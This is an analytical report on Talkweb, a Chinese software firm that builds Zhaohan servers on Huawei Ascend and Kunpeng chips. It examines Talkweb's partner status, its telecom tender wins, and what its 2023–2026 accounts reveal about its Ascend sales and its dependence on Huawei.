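# Talkweb and its Zhaohan servers built on Huawei Ascend chips

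## Talkweb and Huawei's system of server partners

Talkweb Information System is a software company in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, that also builds servers and PCs around Huawei's processors under its own brand, Zhaohan (兆瀚). It has traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since 2008, where it files under its Chinese name, 拓维信息. Huawei designs Ascend, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, but leaves part of the work of building and selling Ascend servers to other companies, including Talkweb. Huawei is private and publishes little about where its chips go, but Talkweb has to publish accounts, and for 2024 it named its largest customers and suppliers. Its filings are therefore one of the few public sources on who buys and sells Ascend hardware.

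### Ascend, Kunpeng and the division of labour

Ascend (昇腾) chips do the computation for training AI models and for running them once trained (inference). In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) dated the Ascend 310 to 2018 and the larger Ascend 910 to 2019. By 2025, Huawei was connecting up to 384 chips of a later version, the 910C, in a single machine. Xu promised three more generations: the 950 series in 2026, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028.

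A Kunpeng (鲲鹏) processor does a server's ordinary work, such as running databases and office systems. It uses the Arm architecture, as most phone chips do, and Huawei released it in January 2019, according to 拓维信息's *2024年年度报告* (2025), Talkweb's annual report for 2024. AI servers also need a general-purpose processor to run the operating system and feed data to the accelerators, so they often contain both Kunpeng and Ascend chips. A server with only Kunpeng chips is not an AI server. Talkweb sells both kinds of server, as well as PCs, so a Zhaohan machine with a Huawei processor doesn't necessarily have an Ascend chip.

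Huawei alone designs the chips, supplies them on boards or cards, and writes the base software. For Ascend, that software is mainly CANN, which translates a model's operations into instructions for the chip. A server partner (整机伙伴) buys the boards, fits them into a case with memory, storage, a power supply and cooling, tests the finished server, and sells it under its own name. After delivery, the partner installs the server, helps move the customer's software onto it, and handles repairs.

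Xu promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025 and said, "Our monetization strategy for AI is focused on hardware." Under that strategy, Huawei also earns money when Talkweb sells a server. Huawei is Talkweb's largest supplier and one of its largest customers.

How much engineering the partner does is harder to tell. By April 2021, Huawei had given Talkweb's server company permission to develop and make its own servers and PCs on Huawei's Kunpeng mainboards, according to 格隆匯's *拓維信息(002261.SZ):以自有資金收購湘江鯤鵬35%股權* (2021), a news service's summary of a Talkweb notice. For the Ascend product line, Huawei had given it "OEM rights", which often means selling a machine of someone else's design under one's own name. Talkweb later tried to develop a training server around a new Ascend chip and recorded about 1.4 million yuan of the development cost as an asset, but 拓维信息 lists the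 project as terminated at the end of 2024. One abandoned project doesn't show that Huawei designed Talkweb's other Ascend machines, but it is a reason not to assume that Talkweb designed the machines it sells under its own brand.

### Huawei's partner grades

Huawei runs separate partner programmes for its two chip families, 昇腾万里 for Ascend and 鲲鹏展翅 for Kunpeng, and grades partners in each by product type. In 2024 Talkweb's server subsidiary obtained the "preferred" grade (优选级) as a maker of complete Ascend machines. 拓维信息 (2026) reported that in 2025 the same subsidiary obtained the "certified" grade (认证级) twice, as a maker of Ascend components and as a maker of complete Kunpeng machines. The three grades are for different categories, so the change from "preferred" to "certified" is neither a promotion nor a demotion.

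Talkweb reports the grades but not Huawei's conditions for them. A grade might depend on sales, trained staff, technical tests or some mix of these, and a buyer can't tell which from the label alone. The grade does show that Huawei accepts Talkweb as a supplier in that category, but not how much Talkweb sells.

Talkweb says it was in the first group of partners for complete Ascend servers, a claim that could be checked against Huawei's records. It also calls itself a strategic partner of Huawei "in all respects", from Kunpeng and Ascend to cloud services, large models and the open-source version of Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system. That description is closer to advertising. Partnership with Huawei is common. By Talkweb's own figure, the Kunpeng and Ascend programmes had more than 8,500 partners at the end of 2024, including many that don't make servers.

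### From exam marking to servers

According to 拓维信息 (2021), Talkweb was founded on 20 May 1996. Little in its first two decades suggested that it would move into hardware. It wrote software for telecom operators and later for motorways, factories and schools, including a messaging service between schools and parents. *强链补链在行动* (李, 杨 and 张, 2021), a feature in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, presents the company as typical of the Chinese software industry, which moved from selling programs to selling services and then to selling software and hardware together.

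Talkweb's history was less smooth than that account suggests. In 2015 the company bet heavily on acquisitions. 拓维信息 (2015) set out a plan to buy, for 810 million yuan, the 90 percent of the mobile games company Huorong that Talkweb did not already own. A few months later, 拓维信息 (2015) announced a plan to buy several education companies. The most important was Haiyuntian, which supplies the systems examiners use to mark scanned papers from the national university entrance exam.

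The education companies that Talkweb bought fell short of their profit forecasts. 拓维信息's *非公开发行股票申请文件反馈意见的回复* (2020) gives the figures, in reply to questions China's securities regulator asked about the purchases when Talkweb wanted to issue new shares. Haiyuntian earned 86 million yuan in 2017 against a forecast of 90 million. In 2019 it earned 53 million against a forecast of 140 million, because it already held much of the exam-marking market and its newer services grew slowly. Changzheng, which sells teaching materials to kindergartens, lost 34 million yuan in 2018, when the valuers had forecast a profit of 81 million. The group lost 1.37 billion yuan that year.

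Talkweb's relationship with Huawei was by then its most promising asset. It began in 2017 with software, when Talkweb started building applications for schools and other public bodies on Huawei's cloud platform. In 2019 it moved to Kunpeng, which cost Talkweb money before it brought any in. In January 2020 Talkweb cut its profit forecast for 2019 from 60–90 million yuan to 15–22 million. The first reason given in 拓维信息's *2019年年度业绩预告修正公告* (2020) is higher development spending on Kunpeng products, including a packaged system for schools and a motorway toll network.

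Talkweb's change of identity took longer. It still called education its main channel in the summary of its 2019 annual report, *2019年年度报告摘要* (拓维信息, 2020). In September 2020 it was still planning to buy AI servers from Huawei as an ordinary user, and the budget for its share issue included ten Huawei Atlas 800 machines at 360,000 yuan each. Talkweb did not state outright until 2023 that its strategy had shifted considerably as the work with Huawei deepened, and that school messaging was no longer a priority (拓维信息, 2023).

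Talkweb still runs its older businesses, though. Haiyuntian supplied marking systems for the entrance exam in 18 provinces in 2024, Huorong publishes games, and the motorway and telecom software continues. These businesses matter to the server trade because they meant Talkweb already had public-sector customers using its software when it started selling hardware.

### Xiangjiang Kunpeng

Most of the server business sits in a subsidiary called Xiangjiang Kunpeng (湘江鲲鹏), which was created on the government's initiative. On 10 September 2019 the city of Changsha and the committee that runs its Xiangjiang New Area signed an agreement with Huawei to develop a Kunpeng industry. Four companies then set up Xiangjiang Kunpeng under the direction of the city and the committee, as a joint venture to make servers, according to 格隆匯's *拓維信息(002261.SZ):出資7000萬元參設湘江鯤鵬 將代工華為鯤鵬服務器和PC* (2019). Talkweb subscribed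 70 million of the 200 million yuan in capital, for a 35 percent stake. Xiangjiang Zhineng took 25 percent, and Hengmao Gaoke and Xinhangtian Lu took 20 percent each.

The venture was founded on 3 December 2019. Investors noticed, and over 23 and 24 December Talkweb's shares outperformed the market by more than 20 percentage points. This obliged the company to publish a notice on unusual trading, 拓维信息's *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2019).

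Production began at the end of April 2020. By the end of that year Xiangjiang Kunpeng had orders for about 600 million yuan and had booked 241 million as revenue, according to 拓维信息's *2020年年度报告摘要* (2021). In July 2020 the company won an order to replace the servers at an exam-marking centre in Guizhou, which then used them for that summer's entrance exam. In September it won a place in China Unicom's purchase of general-purpose servers. Talkweb had sold software to both sectors for years. These orders were for Kunpeng machines, so they are not evidence of demand for Ascend.

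Talkweb then bought out its partners. In spring 2021 it acquired another 35 percent of the company, which raised its stake to 70 percent and gave it control. It bought 15 percent from Hengmao Gaoke for 30 million yuan, the stake's nominal share of the registered capital, even though the company had been in production for a year. Xinhangtian Lu, which sold the other 20 percent, had not yet paid in any of the 40 million yuan it owed. By April 2024 Talkweb owned the whole company, whose registered capital had risen to 500 million yuan, as 拓维信息 (2024) disclosed.

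### Local governments as partners and buyers

Talkweb repeated the Changsha model elsewhere. It says it has these "platform companies" in Hunan, Guizhou, Chongqing, Jiangxi and Gansu. Each gives Talkweb a local company to sell through and gives the local government a computing business in its area.

The Gansu company, Jiuxiao Kunpeng, dates from November 2020. It followed a framework agreement that July between Talkweb, the Lanzhou government and Huawei, mentioned in a broker's note by 唐, 宋 and 何. Talkweb holds 66.6 percent of the company, and an investment company from Lanzhou's high-tech zone holds the rest. The Guizhou company, Yunshang Kunpeng, followed in December 2020 with registered capital of 100 million yuan. Talkweb holds 70 percent, an industrial holding group from the Gui'an New Area holds 22 percent, and a Guizhou big-data company holds 8 percent. The group operates in Chongqing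 through Xinhong Zhisuan, and in 2024 it added a Jiangxi company, Baichuan Kunteng.

A tender in Guizhou shows how useful a local shareholder can be. In November 2022 a company in Gui'an invited bids for the IT equipment of a computing hub that was to combine supercomputing, AI computing and scientific data. Yunshang Kunpeng bid, and Talkweb had to declare a conflict of interest because the holding group that owned 22 percent of Yunshang Kunpeng also owned 60 percent of the buyer (拓维信息, *关于控股子公司参与全国一体化算力网络国家（贵州）主枢纽中心IT设备采购（一期）项目投标暨关联交易的公告*, 2022). Yunshang Kunpeng won the contract, which was worth 183.2 million yuan and allowed 30 days to complete the work (拓维信息, *关于控股子公司收到中标通知书及签署合同的公告*, 2022).

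Nothing in this suggests a breach of the rules. The tender was public, and Talkweb's independent directors and its sponsoring bank reviewed the deal. But the buyer's parent stood to share in the seller's profit, so the order is weaker evidence of how Zhaohan servers compare with rival ones than an order from an unrelated buyer would be.

China's domestic substitution programme (信创) underlies these arrangements. It aims to replace foreign hardware and software in government and key industries. People in the trade summarise its scope as "2+8+N", meaning party and government bodies, then eight key sectors such as finance and telecoms, then everyone else. The policy creates demand for Kunpeng servers because offices that have to replace machines with foreign processors need ones with Chinese processors, and Kunpeng is one of the available choices. If a local company with a local-government shareholder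 assembles the Kunpeng machines, some of the money also stays in the region.

Talkweb (拓维信息) describes the programme in 2024 as spreading from provinces and cities down to counties, and in banks from general systems to core ones, with the 2027 date for full replacement approaching. Talkweb sells into this market, so its account should be read with some caution. It does say openly that the platform companies came from catching a "window" of local-government demand.

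The programme covers office PCs and ordinary servers as well as AI equipment, so a county office that replaces its desktops adds to Talkweb's hardware sales without using any accelerators. The programme explains only part of the demand for Ascend, because operators of the largest AI data centres have their own reasons to buy.

### The evidence and its biases

Much of the available information about Zhaohan servers comes from their sellers. Product pages and announcements of tender wins are good evidence that a machine exists and that somebody ordered it, but sellers publicise their wins and leave out lost bids and small deliveries. Talkweb also has a reason to promote its tie to Huawei, which is a large part of what it offers shareholders. It had about 433,000 shareholders at the end of 2025, four times as many as five years earlier.

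The company's accounts are harder to embellish because an auditor checks them, but they combine AI servers, ordinary servers and PCs in a single line, "intelligent computing products". Reading that line as Ascend revenue gives too high a figure. The latest year's accounts warrant further caution because one director, Song Junyi, abstained from the vote on the 2025 report, citing an inability to judge the company's situation correctly.

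Outside reporting has the opposite fault of seldom mentioning Talkweb. At a Huawei forum in Changsha in November 2026, a Hunan official praised Huawei for helping to develop local computing firms. Talkweb is the obvious example, but 中关村在线's *数智共昇 鸿湘有为｜华为智启未来主题论坛亮相2026世界计算大会* (2026), a promotional account of the event, does not mention it. The omission may mean that Talkweb is a minor player, or only that people who write about Ascend focus on Huawei.

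## What product documents and tenders show

Talkweb uses the Zhaohan name for products ranging from laptops to AI training servers. Its annual reports name many of the models and some of the customers but rarely give specifications or order sizes. Huawei's data sheets and the telecom operators' tenders provide some of the missing details.

### The Zhaohan range

Talkweb gives the least detail about its most powerful machines. In 2024 it delivered air-cooled and liquid-cooled Ascend training servers to AI data centres of China Mobile and China Telecom, but 拓维信息 gives no model number for them. Liquid cooling removes heat better than fans, so a data centre can pack liquid-cooled servers more tightly.

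Talkweb's inference servers include the RA5300-B, launched in 2024, and the RA2300-C series, launched in 2025. A related model, the RA2300-A, was the first server off the line at a joint-venture factory in Chongqing in November 2024.

In 2024 Talkweb also launched air-cooled servers with Huawei's Kunpeng 920 processor, in 2U and 4U sizes (a U is about 4.4 cm of rack height). These accept Huawei's Atlas 300I cards, which carry Ascend chips. Talkweb can sell the servers with or without the cards, so an exact sales figure for these servers would not show how many Ascend chips Talkweb had sold. The RH220T-C, from 2025, is even harder to classify because Talkweb calls it only a "high-performance server".

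The PCs are easier to place, since the D585 desktops and L320 laptops run on Kirin chips, which Huawei designs for phones and PCs.

Talkweb also sells all-in-one machines (一体机), which come with their software installed. The 2024 machines included one for government office work and one for monitoring infectious diseases. In 2025 Talkweb released one with AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and another for labelling data, developed with the data company 整数智能.

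### Inside the servers

Talkweb's annual report gives no chip count, memory or power figure for the training servers. The closest public guide is the Atlas 800 (model 9000), which Huawei sold under its own name. Huawei (2021) describes it as a 4U server with Kunpeng 920 and Ascend 910 processors, available with air or liquid cooling. It performs 2.56 quadrillion 16-bit calculations a second and uses 5.6 kW. Its eight 100-gigabit network ports use RoCE, a method that lets servers read each other's memory directly over Ethernet. Training a large model requires many servers, so the speed of these links affects training time.

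Huawei's product page *Atlas 800 Training Server* lists eight Ascend chips, four Kunpeng processors and up to 32 slots for ordinary memory. The Ascend chips also have their own, faster memory. CMC Microsystems, a Canadian organisation that supports chip research, lists 32 GB of it per chip, or 256 GB for the server.

None of these figures is a Zhaohan specification. Huawei's *Atlas 800T A2 Training Server* describes a later machine, and the servers Talkweb delivered in 2024 may well have followed a newer design. Eight chips per server is a reasonable working assumption, but the memory and power of the 2021 machine are only a rough guide to those of the Zhaohan servers.

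Slightly more is public about the RA2300-A, the first server from Talkweb's Chongqing venture. The news site Huanqiu describes it as a 2U machine with a Kunpeng 920 processor. It takes two kinds of Huawei card, the Atlas 300I Pro for inference and the Atlas 300V Pro for analysing video. Huanqiu praises the server's computing power and low energy use but gives no figures for either, and does not mention memory, cooling or the number of cards.

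Huawei's *Atlas 800 Inference Server* describes a 2U server that holds up to eight Atlas 300I cards at 67 watts each. A full set would use 536 watts, about a tenth of what the entire training server uses. The cards vary a good deal, however. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide 12* describes a card from the same series with two Ascend 310-series processors and either 48 or 96 GB of memory. Memory limits the size of model a card can run, so a buyer comparing two inference servers needs to know which cards they contain.

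The Chongqing venture builds the RA2300-A around Huawei's processor and cards, but the launch report doesn't say who designed its mainboard or case.

The division of labour is clearer for the Station X5, a workstation that Talkweb builds on Huawei's KPN and APN modules. KPN stands for Kunpeng Partner Network, and APN is presumably the Ascend equivalent. Huawei's *2025 鲲鹏KPN伙伴优秀实践案例集* (2025), a collection of partner case studies, says that a Kunpeng module combines the processor, network card, bridge chip, memory, power supply circuits and management controller. The partner builds the rest of the machine, including the expansion slots, case and cooling.

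This spares the partner much of the difficult engineering. Huawei counts more than 40 partners and over 50 products since the first partnerships began in May 2024. Talkweb is not among the 11 companies in the casebook, but two of them make workstations for the same purpose. The one from 攀升科技 has a 32-core Kunpeng module and two Atlas 300I Duo cards, and runs DeepSeek models of 32 to 70 billion parameters. The other, from the industrial computer maker AAEON, has room for two AI cards and runs "distilled" DeepSeek models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The Station X5 may differ from both in its details, but building a workstation of this kind is not evidence of unusual engineering skill.

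### China Mobile's AI servers

Talkweb's best-documented AI order came from China Mobile, which awarded the first package of its 2024–2025 intelligent-computing centre purchase in May 2024. In *中移动公布 191亿 AI服务器大单，高度重视 AI算力投资机会*, the brokerage analysts 陈 and 刘 (2024) put the package at 7,994 AI servers plus supporting products, for about 19.1 billion yuan before tax, and considered both the quantity and the unit price higher than expected. Seven companies won shares, and Talkweb's subsidiary Xiangjiang Kunpeng came last.

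| Winner | Share | Implied servers | Implied value (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun Technology | 21.05% | 1,680 | 4.02 |
| Huakun Zhenyu | 17.54% | 1,400 | 3.35 |
| Powerleader | 15.79% | 1,260 | 3.02 |
| Baixin | 14.04% | 1,120 | 2.68 |
| Changjiang Computing | 12.28% | 980 | 2.35 |
| Shenzhou Kuntai | 10.53% | 840 | 2.01 |
| Xiangjiang Kunpeng (Talkweb) | 8.77% | 700 | 1.68 |

The figures in the last two columns are each share multiplied by the totals. If the bidders charged different prices, a company's share of the servers would differ somewhat from its share of the money.

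The shares are in the ratio 12:10:9:8:7:6:5. This regular pattern suggests that China Mobile set the shares beforehand and assigned them by rank. If so, Talkweb's 8.77 percent shows that it ranked seventh among the winners, but not how many servers it could build.

The average price was about 2.39 million yuan per server, including the supporting products, though Talkweb's own price may have been higher or lower. China Unicom bought 2,503 AI servers the same spring at an average winning bid of about 2.05 billion yuan, or roughly 820,000 yuan per server. Bargaining alone can't explain such a wide gap, and the two operators were probably ordering quite different machines. Neither figure is therefore a reliable estimate of what Ascend servers cost in general.

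If each of Talkweb's 700 or so servers held eight Ascend chips, its share would come to about 5,600 chips. But Chinese telecom operators usually run central purchases as framework agreements, under which the winners receive orders over the following months, and the final quantity can differ from the estimate.

Talkweb did deliver some of the machines. In its 2024 annual report, the company attributes a fall in unit sales to a shift towards expensive Ascend training servers, which it was delivering to China Mobile and China Telecom. Its sales to China Mobile that year totalled 1.21 billion yuan, including software and ordinary servers. If the estimate of 1.68 billion is right, Talkweb can't have booked all of it by the end of 2024. It may have booked the rest later, or China Mobile may have ordered less than it planned.

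Some of the servers may have gone to north-eastern China, where Talkweb's revenue rose from 36 million yuan in 2023 to 892 million in 2024. One of China Mobile's new AI centres is in the north-eastern city of Harbin, according to 神州鲲泰 (Shenzhou Kuntai), another of the seven winners. A large delivery there would explain the increase, though Talkweb doesn't name the site.

Shenzhou Kuntai says that its liquid-cooled racks of Kunpeng and Ascend processors support the daily training of China Mobile's Jiutian language model. This is a seller's account of its own product, but it identifies a particular workload. Talkweb's annual report records the delivery of its servers but not how heavily China Mobile uses them or for which models.

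### China Telecom's AI servers

There is less evidence on China Telecom. Its 2023–2024 purchase covered 4,175 AI servers and 1,182 switches for InfiniBand, a fast network for linking servers, for more than 8 billion yuan in total. 神州鲲泰 reports that domestic computing hardware made up 47.35 percent of the quantity. If that share applies to the servers alone, a little under 2,000 of them were domestic. Dividing the total by the number of servers gives at least 1.9 million yuan each, but this is a poor estimate of what an Ascend server cost because the total includes the switches and both domestic and foreign servers.

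Shenzhou Kuntai won places worth more than 110 million yuan in lots 3 and 4, which covered air-cooled and liquid-cooled AI servers. Talkweb delivered both types to China Telecom in 2024, but its annual report gives no lot, rank or price. The match in product types is weak evidence that the deliveries came from this tender. Talkweb's total sales to China Telecom that year, across all products, were 555 million yuan.

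This purchase is separate from China Telecom's much larger one for 2024–2025, which covered an estimated 156,000 servers. Most of those were general-purpose machines, but some were AI servers. Huang (2024), in *Telecommunication servers worth billions are officially released!*, named ZTE, Huakun Zhenyu, Kunlun Technology and Inspur among the winners.

Bid prices in that tender can be mistaken for order sizes. 神州鲲泰 gives its group's bid for lot 4 as 5.93 billion yuan and its share as 11 percent. The bid appears to be a price for the whole lot, in which case the share was worth about 650 million yuan, or about a ninth of the bid.

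### The city AI centres

Talkweb regularly cites three other projects, the AI innovation centres in Changsha, Chongqing and Jinan. Both the 2024 annual report and 拓维信息's *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), its half-year report, say that the company "participated deeply" in building them, but neither says what Talkweb supplied. It could have supplied hundreds of training servers, or only done installation and software work on machines that another company sold.

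Talkweb has other ties to two of these cities, but they are inconclusive. In Changsha, Xiangjiang Kunpeng was an "ecosystem partner" of the national supercomputing centre for 2023–2024. That title isn't evidence of an order, and the supercomputing centre is a separate institution from the AI centre.

The joint-venture factory in Chongqing has a stated capacity of 60,000 servers and 100,000 desktop PCs a year. That figure is a poor guide to output, since the whole Talkweb group sold fewer than 12,000 units of hardware in 2024. The launch report does not connect the factory's servers with the city's AI centre. The documents record no Ascend hardware from Talkweb in any of the three cities, although the true quantity may be large.

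### The 2025 orders

Talkweb's list of new customers for 2025 consists mostly of government offices, financial companies and state-owned enterprises, whereas the 2024 list included telecom operators building large AI centres.

Five of the named buyers ordered DeepSeek all-in-one machines: the ministries of water resources and agriculture, the Hunan data-industry group 湖南数产集团, Xiangtan Steel and a State Grid engineering institute. These machines suit an organisation that wants a language model on its own premises but has few engineers to set one up. Huawei's partner casebook similarly promotes the AAEON workstation as a way to keep sensitive data in-house.

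From Talkweb's descriptions, other wins in the same list appear to be ordinary hardware purchases. Bank of Changsha bought hardware for its data centre, Hunan's provincial offices bought computing infrastructure, and Guizhou's rural credit cooperatives bought servers. A Jiangxi government information centre was replacing existing equipment with domestic products, and Founder Securities was expanding its cloud system. Some of this equipment may contain Ascend chips, but the descriptions give no reason to assume so.

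Talkweb doesn't publish the size of any of these all-in-one orders. A ministry that wants to try DeepSeek could buy a single machine, and the annual report could list that order the same way as a purchase of several hundred. The orders do show that Talkweb can find buyers outside the telecom operators, sometimes among its software customers. It was already helping the water ministry develop a language model for the water sector in 2024. But because their size is unknown, the five orders are much weaker evidence of Ascend sales than a share in a purchase of 7,994 servers.

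Most of these wins already appear in Talkweb's half-year report for 2025, which also shows that hardware revenue fell by about two-thirds from a year earlier. Talkweb blames the fall mainly on delays in "acceptance" (验收), the customer's formal confirmation that the equipment meets the contract. A server can therefore be at a customer's site for months before Talkweb records the sale.

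## What the accounts show: units, customers, margins and dependence on Huawei

In 2024 Talkweb's hardware revenue grew by 17 percent, while the number of machines it sold fell by half. Its gross margin on hardware, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, fell from 12.2 to 6.8 percent.

Money in the table below is in millions of yuan. "Hardware" is the line Talkweb calls intelligent computing products. The 2025 column comes from the summary of Talkweb's annual report, and the 2026 column from an AI-generated overview of its half-year results. A dash means the column's source doesn't give that figure.

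| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 (unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 3,154 | 4,107 | 3,171 | about 1,310 |
| Hardware revenue | 1,776 | 2,072 | – | – |
| Units sold | 24,187 | 11,940 | – | – |
| Hardware gross margin | 12.2% | 6.8% | – | – |
| Net profit | 45 | −100 | 64 | 69 |
| Net profit without one-off items | 16 | −101 | −40 | – |

### Fewer machines at higher prices

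Hardware revenue per machine sold was about 73,400 yuan in 2023 and 173,500 yuan in 2024. Talkweb attributes the fall in unit sales to the shift towards expensive Ascend training servers.

That explains the higher average, but 173,500 yuan is still far too little for a training server. Servers in China Mobile's 2024 tender averaged about 2.39 million yuan each, including supporting products. For its average to be that low, Talkweb must have sold more than a dozen cheaper machines for every training server sold at the tender price.

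At the same price, Talkweb's entire hardware revenue for 2024 would have paid for about 870 training servers, which is a rough ceiling on the number it sold. At eight chips each, those servers would contain just under 7,000 Ascend chips. China Mobile's price and Talkweb's reported revenue both exclude value-added tax, so they are directly comparable.

The true number should be lower, because 870 training servers would leave no revenue from the other 11,000 machines. If those machines sold for the 2023 average of 73,400 yuan, Talkweb would have sold about 520 training servers, or 4 percent of its units and 60 percent of its hardware revenue. This is only an illustration, since the 2023 average may include some AI servers.

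The ceiling also depends heavily on the price. At the roughly 820,000 yuan China Unicom paid per AI server, the same revenue would cover about 2,500 servers, or somewhat more if that price included tax. Even so, at least three-quarters of the machines Talkweb sold in 2024 must have been cheaper.

Talkweb's explanation for the fall in units is therefore incomplete. Selling several hundred training servers adds to the count and can't by itself explain why Talkweb sold 12,000 fewer other machines. Sales of ordinary servers and PCs must have fallen by roughly half. The accounts are consistent with either of two causes: government offices and banks may have bought fewer of them, or Talkweb may have put its staff and money into the telecom orders instead.

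Talkweb also had 6,971 machines in stock at the end of 2024, about seven months of sales at that year's pace. The count doesn't separate desktops from training servers. The difference matters because Talkweb's accounting policy is generally to value hardware stock by age, and a new chip generation can make an expensive server hard to sell.

### What Talkweb earns on a server

Hardware revenue rose by 295 million yuan in 2024, but gross profit on hardware fell from 217 million to 140 million yuan. Hardware brought in half of the company's revenue but only a quarter of its gross profit. Talkweb's "other" line, under which it describes only its games business, had a gross profit of 95 million yuan on revenue of 167 million.

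Talkweb doesn't explain the lower margin. The most likely reason is the shift to big telecom orders. Huawei supplies the most valuable parts of an Ascend server, so much of the customer's money goes to Huawei, and an operator buying thousands of servers at once can push assemblers to accept a smaller share of the rest. Gross profit per machine rose from about 9,000 to 11,700 yuan, but only because the average machine sold for much more.

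The server business also ties up a lot of cash. Talkweb's operations used 1.17 billion yuan in 2023 and brought in 775 million in 2024. This swing could occur if Talkweb pays for boards months before its customers pay for servers, although the figures cover all of its businesses. Its finance costs rose from 9 million to 43 million yuan over the same period, which it attributes to heavier borrowing.

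Talkweb's company-wide gross profit in 2024 was 573 million yuan, while selling, administration, research and finance cost 586 million. Gross profit therefore didn't quite cover running costs, even before any write-downs, in a year when the company delivered a record value of hardware.

### The customers

Five customers accounted for 73 percent of Talkweb's sales in 2024.

| Customer | Sales (million yuan) | Share of total |
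|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 1,209 | 29.4% |
| Huawei | 1,051 | 25.6% |
| China Telecom | 555 | 13.5% |
| SenseTime | 112 | 2.7% |
| China Unicom | 61 | 1.5% |

Talkweb claims more than 1,500 government and business customers, but none outside this list can have spent more than about 61 million yuan with it that year. The ministries, banks and provincial offices in its announcements are small buyers compared with the telecom operators.

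The figures cover everything each customer bought, including software, so they set only an upper limit on Ascend sales. SenseTime, for example, is an AI company and could well use accelerators, but Talkweb doesn't say what it bought. At China Mobile's price per server, SenseTime's whole account would pay for 47 training servers.

### What Huawei buys

Judging by Talkweb's accounts, Huawei is more likely to be a customer for its technical services than for its servers. Talkweb doesn't say that Huawei buys servers from it.

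China Mobile and China Telecom together spent 1.76 billion yuan. If they spent it all on hardware, other customers, including Huawei, accounted for only about 310 million yuan of hardware revenue, and at least 740 million yuan of Huawei's spending must have gone on something else. But both operators may also have bought software, and every yuan they spent on it means Huawei could have bought another yuan of hardware.

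The services business gives better evidence. Revenue from the line "industry cloud and services" rose by 68 percent in 2024, to 1.78 billion yuan, but its costs rose by 92 percent and its margin fell from 27.6 to 17.6 percent. Talkweb also seems to have hired many people. Its research staff fell from 978 in 2023, or 17.9 percent of the workforce, to 950 in 2024, or 10.1 percent, which implies that the whole workforce grew from about 5,460 to 9,370 people.

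Talkweb appears to have been hiring engineers to work on customers' projects at modest margins. Huawei was most likely paying for them, since the two big telecom customers seem to have spent mostly on servers. In the same year, Talkweb set up four subsidiaries under the name Yunchuang (云创), one in Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters. This is weak evidence of work for Huawei, because Talkweb doesn't say what the subsidiaries do.

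Services probably make up most of the 1.05 billion yuan, but no document confirms it. When Talkweb invested in Xiangjiang Kunpeng in 2019, the plan was for the new company to make Kunpeng servers and PCs on contract for Huawei. Some of the total could therefore be payment for that kind of work, or for finished servers that Huawei passed on to its own customers.

### Dependence on Huawei as a supplier

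Huawei was by far Talkweb's largest supplier in 2024, providing 1.40 billion yuan of goods and services, or 61.3 percent of Talkweb's purchases. The third-largest, Beijing Zhongjia Huixi (北京中嘉汇溪科技), supplied 4.7 percent. The fourth-largest was a Swiss subsidiary of the games publisher Electronic Arts, whose *Plants vs. Zombies 2* Talkweb distributes.

Talkweb's second-largest supplier was Huakun Zhenyu, a rival maker of Ascend servers. Talkweb bought 280 million yuan of goods or services from it, 12.2 percent of its total purchases. Talkweb may have needed parts or finished machines to fill an order on time. If it resold finished servers, both companies would count the same machines as sales, and adding up the revenues of Huawei's partners would overstate the number of servers in use.

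Talkweb depends on Huawei more than Huawei depends on it. Talkweb has no other designer of Ascend boards to turn to, so an interruption in supply would also put its server sales to China Mobile and China Telecom at risk. Huawei has at least six other partners that won shares of the same China Mobile tender. If Huawei does buy mainly services from Talkweb, a dispute between the two companies would hurt both halves of Talkweb's business.

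### The jump in the north-east

Talkweb's revenue in the north-east jumped from 36 million to 892 million yuan in 2024. A delivery to China Mobile's new AI centre in Harbin could explain the increase.

At least some of the increase very probably came from China Mobile, Huawei or China Telecom. Without them, even if SenseTime and China Unicom had made all their purchases in the north-east, Talkweb would have needed at least 12 more customers there, each spending as much as China Unicom did nationwide, in a region where it had hardly any business the year before. China Telecom's total of 555 million yuan is too small to explain the increase alone, but China Mobile's 1.21 billion is large enough.

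Talkweb's gross margin in the region fell from about 37.5 percent in 2023, a level typical of software, to 4.75 percent in 2024, which suggests hardware sales. If the older business carried on unchanged, the added revenue had a gross margin of about 3.4 percent. At that margin, a server priced at 2.39 million yuan would bring in a gross profit of about 80,000 yuan.

The timing fits too. China Mobile announced the winners of its tender in May 2024, and Talkweb's revenue rose from 1.73 billion yuan in the first half of that year to 2.38 billion in the second.

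A delivery of training servers to Harbin is therefore the best explanation, but this is an inference. Talkweb's sales to Huawei were also large enough to produce the jump, and Talkweb may assign revenue to the region where the buyer signs the contract rather than where the servers run. If all 892 million yuan went on training servers at China Mobile's average price, it bought about 370.

### 2025 and the first half of 2026

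Talkweb's total revenue fell by 22.8 percent in 2025, to 3.17 billion yuan. The company had blamed a steep fall in hardware revenue in the first half mainly on customers who were slow to accept deliveries. If those delays were the only cause, the missing revenue should have appeared in the accounts once the customers signed for the deliveries.

Revenue at Talkweb (拓维信息) was 37 percent lower in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and 6 percent lower in the fourth. Some acceptances may have slipped into 2026. The telecom orders of 2024 may also have been an unusual peak that smaller orders from ministries and banks didn't replace. Quarterly revenue for hardware alone would help to settle this, because growth in services could hide a late recovery in servers or a further fall.

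Talkweb's balance sheet shrank along with its sales. During 2025 its liabilities halved to 1.41 billion yuan, and its operations brought in 778 million yuan in cash. Both would be expected if the company was collecting payment for old orders and taking on fewer new ones. In April 2026 the board approved a plan to seek up to 6.5 billion yuan in bank credit, about twice its 2025 revenue. That limit leaves room for large hardware orders, but it isn't evidence that Talkweb has them.

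Talkweb reported a profit of 64 million yuan for 2025, but one-off items contributed 104 million, about 90 million of it in the first quarter. Without them, the company lost 40 million yuan, compared with a loss of 101 million on the same basis in 2024.

The evidence for 2026 is thin. The AI-generated overview on an English translation of Talkweb's *2026 Interim Report Summary* (2026) gives first-half revenue of about 1.31 billion yuan and net profit of 69.2 million. Talkweb (拓维信息) also reported revenue of 1.31 billion for the first half of 2025, so the software may have copied the wrong column. But the profit figure differs from the 78.8 million of a year earlier, which is weak evidence against that explanation. If the figures are right, sales had stopped falling but hadn't recovered.

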